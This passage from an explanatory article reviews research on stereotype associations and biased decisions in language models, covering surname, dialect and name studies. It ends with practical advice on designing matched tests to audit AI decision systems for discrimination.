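The Claude result is the easier of the two large drops to attribute to reasoning, because it comes from one model with reasoning switched on or off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of their difference.

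Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which people rate as neutral but which tend to appear near pleasant and unpleasant words respectively. Reasoning did not lower the scores for these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead lead the model to apply what it learned in training about how to treat social groups. If so, a low score could mean that the model gives balanced answers when a test is recognisably about stereotypes. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the model might still be biased in other ways, and they did not measure its decisions.

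### Who should lead the workshop?

Bai and colleagues measured decisions with their LLM Relative Decision Test, in which a model writes short profiles of two people and then recommends who should get each of two roles. In one prompt, Julia and Ben are a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. In another, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and one has to draw "painful" and the other "joyful". The score is the share of assignments that go against the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

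The models made biased assignments for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the association test. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary job and the White candidate for an executive job. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the association prompts.

To test whether association scores predicted biased decisions, the team had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.68, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.4. The article calls this an increase in the "chance", but it is a ratio of odds. If decisions were biased half the time at a score of 0, they would be biased 73% of the time at a score of 1 and 60% of the time at 0.43, the score from the school subjects.

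The association scores from prompts also predicted decisions better than WEAT scores did. The comparison was not quite fair to WEAT, because GPT-4's own vectors were unavailable and the WEAT scores had to come from OpenAI's separate embedding models. But prompt-based scores also predicted decisions better in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors are public.

The figure of 2.68 probably overstates what a separate association test would predict. When GPT-4 did the second task, the text it was continuing included its answers to the first. After writing "Ben" after "management", it may be more likely to give Ben the management workshop. The two tasks also used closely matching content, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. The prompt gave no reason to prefer either person for either workshop.

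### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested the link with much more information about each applicant. Some surnames in Chile suggest social class, and earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents found that high-status surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. The study used ten of these high-status surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were included to check whether models were responding to status or just to an unusual name.

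Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. The association test had the model divide 100 points of probability among possible universities or types of school for someone with a given surname. The decision test had it score 192 invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Every applicant came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and the model scored the same evidence with an elite surname, a common surname and no name.

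The table shows the elite result minus the common one. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Model | Association (points of probability) | Decision (score points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.32) | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 (−0.38 to 0.53) | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 (−0.66 to 0.44) | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 (−4.06 to 1.12) | −0.049 |
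| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 (−0.89 to 1.93) | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.01) | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 (−6.90 to 4.44) | −0.034 |

Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano assigned significantly more high-status probability to elite surnames than to common ones, and all eight assigned more to elite surnames than to rare ones. But the same surnames hardly changed the models' decisions. Abdullah X counted an effect as practically zero only if the data could rule out anything beyond 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. It set this margin in advance because failing to detect an effect does not by itself show that the effect is small. Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek met this standard. The two GPT models' results were too imprecise, and Llama's small advantage for elite surnames was close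 to the margin.

Whether 0.10 standard deviations is negligible depends on the decision. If scores follow a normal curve and the cut-off admits 10% of applicants, a shift of that size would raise the share admitted to about 12%. The effects measured in the five models were much smaller, at most 0.031.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. This correlation uses effects measured in raw score points, although the models used very different parts of the scale. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19. Comparing individual pairs of surnames within each model gave 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07.

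Nearly all the effects on decisions were close to zero, so the association had little to predict. Individual rows of the table provide stronger evidence. For example, Gemini gave elite surnames a 62-point higher probability of high status, but its decisions did not measurably change.

The models also differed in whether they stated the association when a prompt allowed them to answer that a surname was not enough information. Gemini still inferred a status from every elite surname. GPT-5.4 Mini always declined, although it had shown an association of 40.8 points when required to answer. The same models can therefore rank very differently depending on whether a test allows abstention.

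The study is limited to eight models and invented applicants, and the evidence about each applicant was explicit and easy to compare. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs, try an English version and test DeepSeek through another provider, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

### Dialect as the only clue

An earlier study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), found an effect on decisions with a subtler signal than a name. It adapted the "matched guise" technique, in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. A language model reads a tweet in African American English ("I be so happy") or the same tweet in standard American English ("I am so happy"), in a prompt that doesn't mention race. The researchers then compare the probabilities the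 model gives to words that might describe the writer.

The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than the ones Americans chose to describe African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. But when prompts asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved the answers to direct questions without clearly changing the associations with the dialect.

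The models also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials for an unspecified crime, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant's text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Experiments with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

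However, the decisions resembled an association test, because the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "convicted" and "acquitted" and gave the model only the defendant's text as evidence. The gap of 6.6 percentage points therefore doesn't show how much dialect would matter in a case with witnesses and documents.

One possible source of the bias is the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally score answers in mainstream English higher than answers in African American English, even when the prompt is in African American English. Training on these scores could lead a language model to favour the mainstream dialect, but the finding doesn't establish that the bias in decisions arose this way.

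*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, September 2026) extended the method to housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English. All ten models tested linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English was linked with more favorable adjectives than standard American English when the prompt was about a tenant, but less favorable ones when it was about a roommate. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The study measured adjectives rather than decisions, so it is evidence that the associations persist in newer models, but not that landlords' software would reject anyone.

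### Why the results can differ

The workshop and surname studies may both be right, because they tested different kinds of decision. Bai and colleagues' prompts make the model choose between two people. If the two are otherwise equal, even a slight bias can determine the choice every time, while the same bias would barely change a score out of 100.

When the team instead asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person, it was less biased overall but still biased. For unfavourable roles, the average rate of "yes" was 0.85 for members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for others. For favourable roles, the rates were 0.97 and 0.93 respectively.

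Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared the two formats more directly. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in each dialect, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects widened for most traits when the models saw the tweets side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by 52% on average. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase, so the effect of format varies by model. The models rated tweets rather than job applicants, but ranking applicants also involves comparing them.

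Other evidence can also outweigh a stereotype, as it can in classifiers trained on embeddings. Suppose a stereotype adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing Ben, about the effect of one point of association in GPT-4. With no other evidence, this raises his chance from 50% to 73%. If other evidence favours Julia by 4 on the same scale, the stereotype raises Ben's chance only from 1.8% to 4.7%. The stereotype multiplies his odds by the same factor in both cases, but it changes far fewer decisions in the second.

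Every profile in the surname study included such evidence. Some prompts left out the explicit weights for each kind of evidence and had the model give an overall judgment. Elite surnames still had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, so the weights alone probably don't explain the null result.

The signal used, such as a name or dialect, can also change the answer. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, with both kinds of signal. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the name. In the other, they judged short texts written in two dialects.

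| Question | Black names minus White names (percentage points) | African American English minus standard English (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |

With names, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, but 18 rated them as less self-disciplined. Using the self-discipline ratings to predict the hireability ratings would therefore have given the wrong direction. With dialect, judgments of both character and hireability were unfavourable, the latter in all 19 models.

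Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid bias against names in hiring, which is easy to test for, and may have overcorrected. This explanation fits the results, but it can't be checked directly because the training data are not public. The dialect gap may also partly reflect how formal the texts sound. The experiment can't rule this out because it did not include informal standard English for comparison.

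Models are not always fair when the group is obvious. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often widened the gap, at least when the tweets were shown side by side, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest. Some of Bai and colleagues' prompts also named race openly, but they asked for decisions that looked harmless, such as who draws which word.

The studies also used different models. Bai and colleagues' main results come from 2023 and 2024, while the surname study used models from as late as 2026. A more decisive test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same current models the same applicants in pairs and alone, with little evidence and with a lot, and would measure the association separately.

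### Running a matched test

A company can also test its decisions directly, without an association score. In a matched test, an auditor changes only the group signal, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names on résumés. The best starting cases are realistic and include some near the cut-off. Each group needs several names, because any one name may also suggest an age, a class or a famous person.

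The test should run the whole system the company uses, including its real prompt, the other documents the model sees and the cut-off. If the model normally ranks applicants against each other, it must also do so in the test. The auditor then compares the groups' average scores and the share of each group selected.

The number of cases needed depends on how much the score varies between two versions of the same application. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences and *n* is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

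$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the surname study, 192 pairs gave a margin of about 0.45 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5.4 Nano. This implies *s* was about 3 points for Claude and 40 for Nano. To measure Nano as precisely as Claude, an auditor would need about 160 times as many pairs, or roughly 30,000.

An average can also hide differences that cancel out. If a name raises one applicant's score by 3 points and lowers another's by 3, the average effect is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction:

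$$\text{gap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{score}_{i,1}-\text{score}_{i,2}\big|$$

This would be 3 in the example. But a model that gives different answers to identical prompts will have a gap above zero even if it ignores the group signal. Running each version twice shows how much of the gap comes from this variation.

Auditors also need to account for missing answers. In Törnberg's dialect experiment, the three Gemini models returned only 75–80% of the answers, partly because they refused some questions about negative traits. If a model refuses more often for one group than for another, leaving out the refusals can hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

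### What a matched test can miss

A test can give false reassurance if it covers only the signals an auditor thinks to change. The 19 models Törnberg tested would all have passed a test for discrimination against Black names in hiring, but all of them gave the same text a lower hireability rating when it was written in African American English. Deleting names from applications would still leave the dialect in.

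Holding everything else fixed also removes real differences between applicants. People from different groups often write about different subjects, which is why Hofmann and colleagues also compared unmatched tweets. A model might ignore surnames but give extra credit for unpaid internships, which richer applicants can more easily afford. A matched test of surnames would show no difference, even if the model selected far more applicants from rich families. To find that kind of gap, a company has to compare outcomes for its actual applicants. It then has to ask whether the criteria behind the gap are justified.

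A model that passes a test in one format may fail it in another. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both dialects the same ratings. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the dialects' ratings narrowed for some traits and widened for others. When it rated them side by side, the gap widened for eight of the 12 traits.

Most matched tests also treat each decision as separate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases when they adapt their choices to earlier results. Suppose a system hires two people from one group who do well and then keeps choosing from that group. It will learn little about other groups, and the gap in hiring can grow even if the model started without a preference. A test run before deployment can't detect a bias that has not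 yet formed, so the auditor would have to simulate a long series of decisions or keep checking the real ones.
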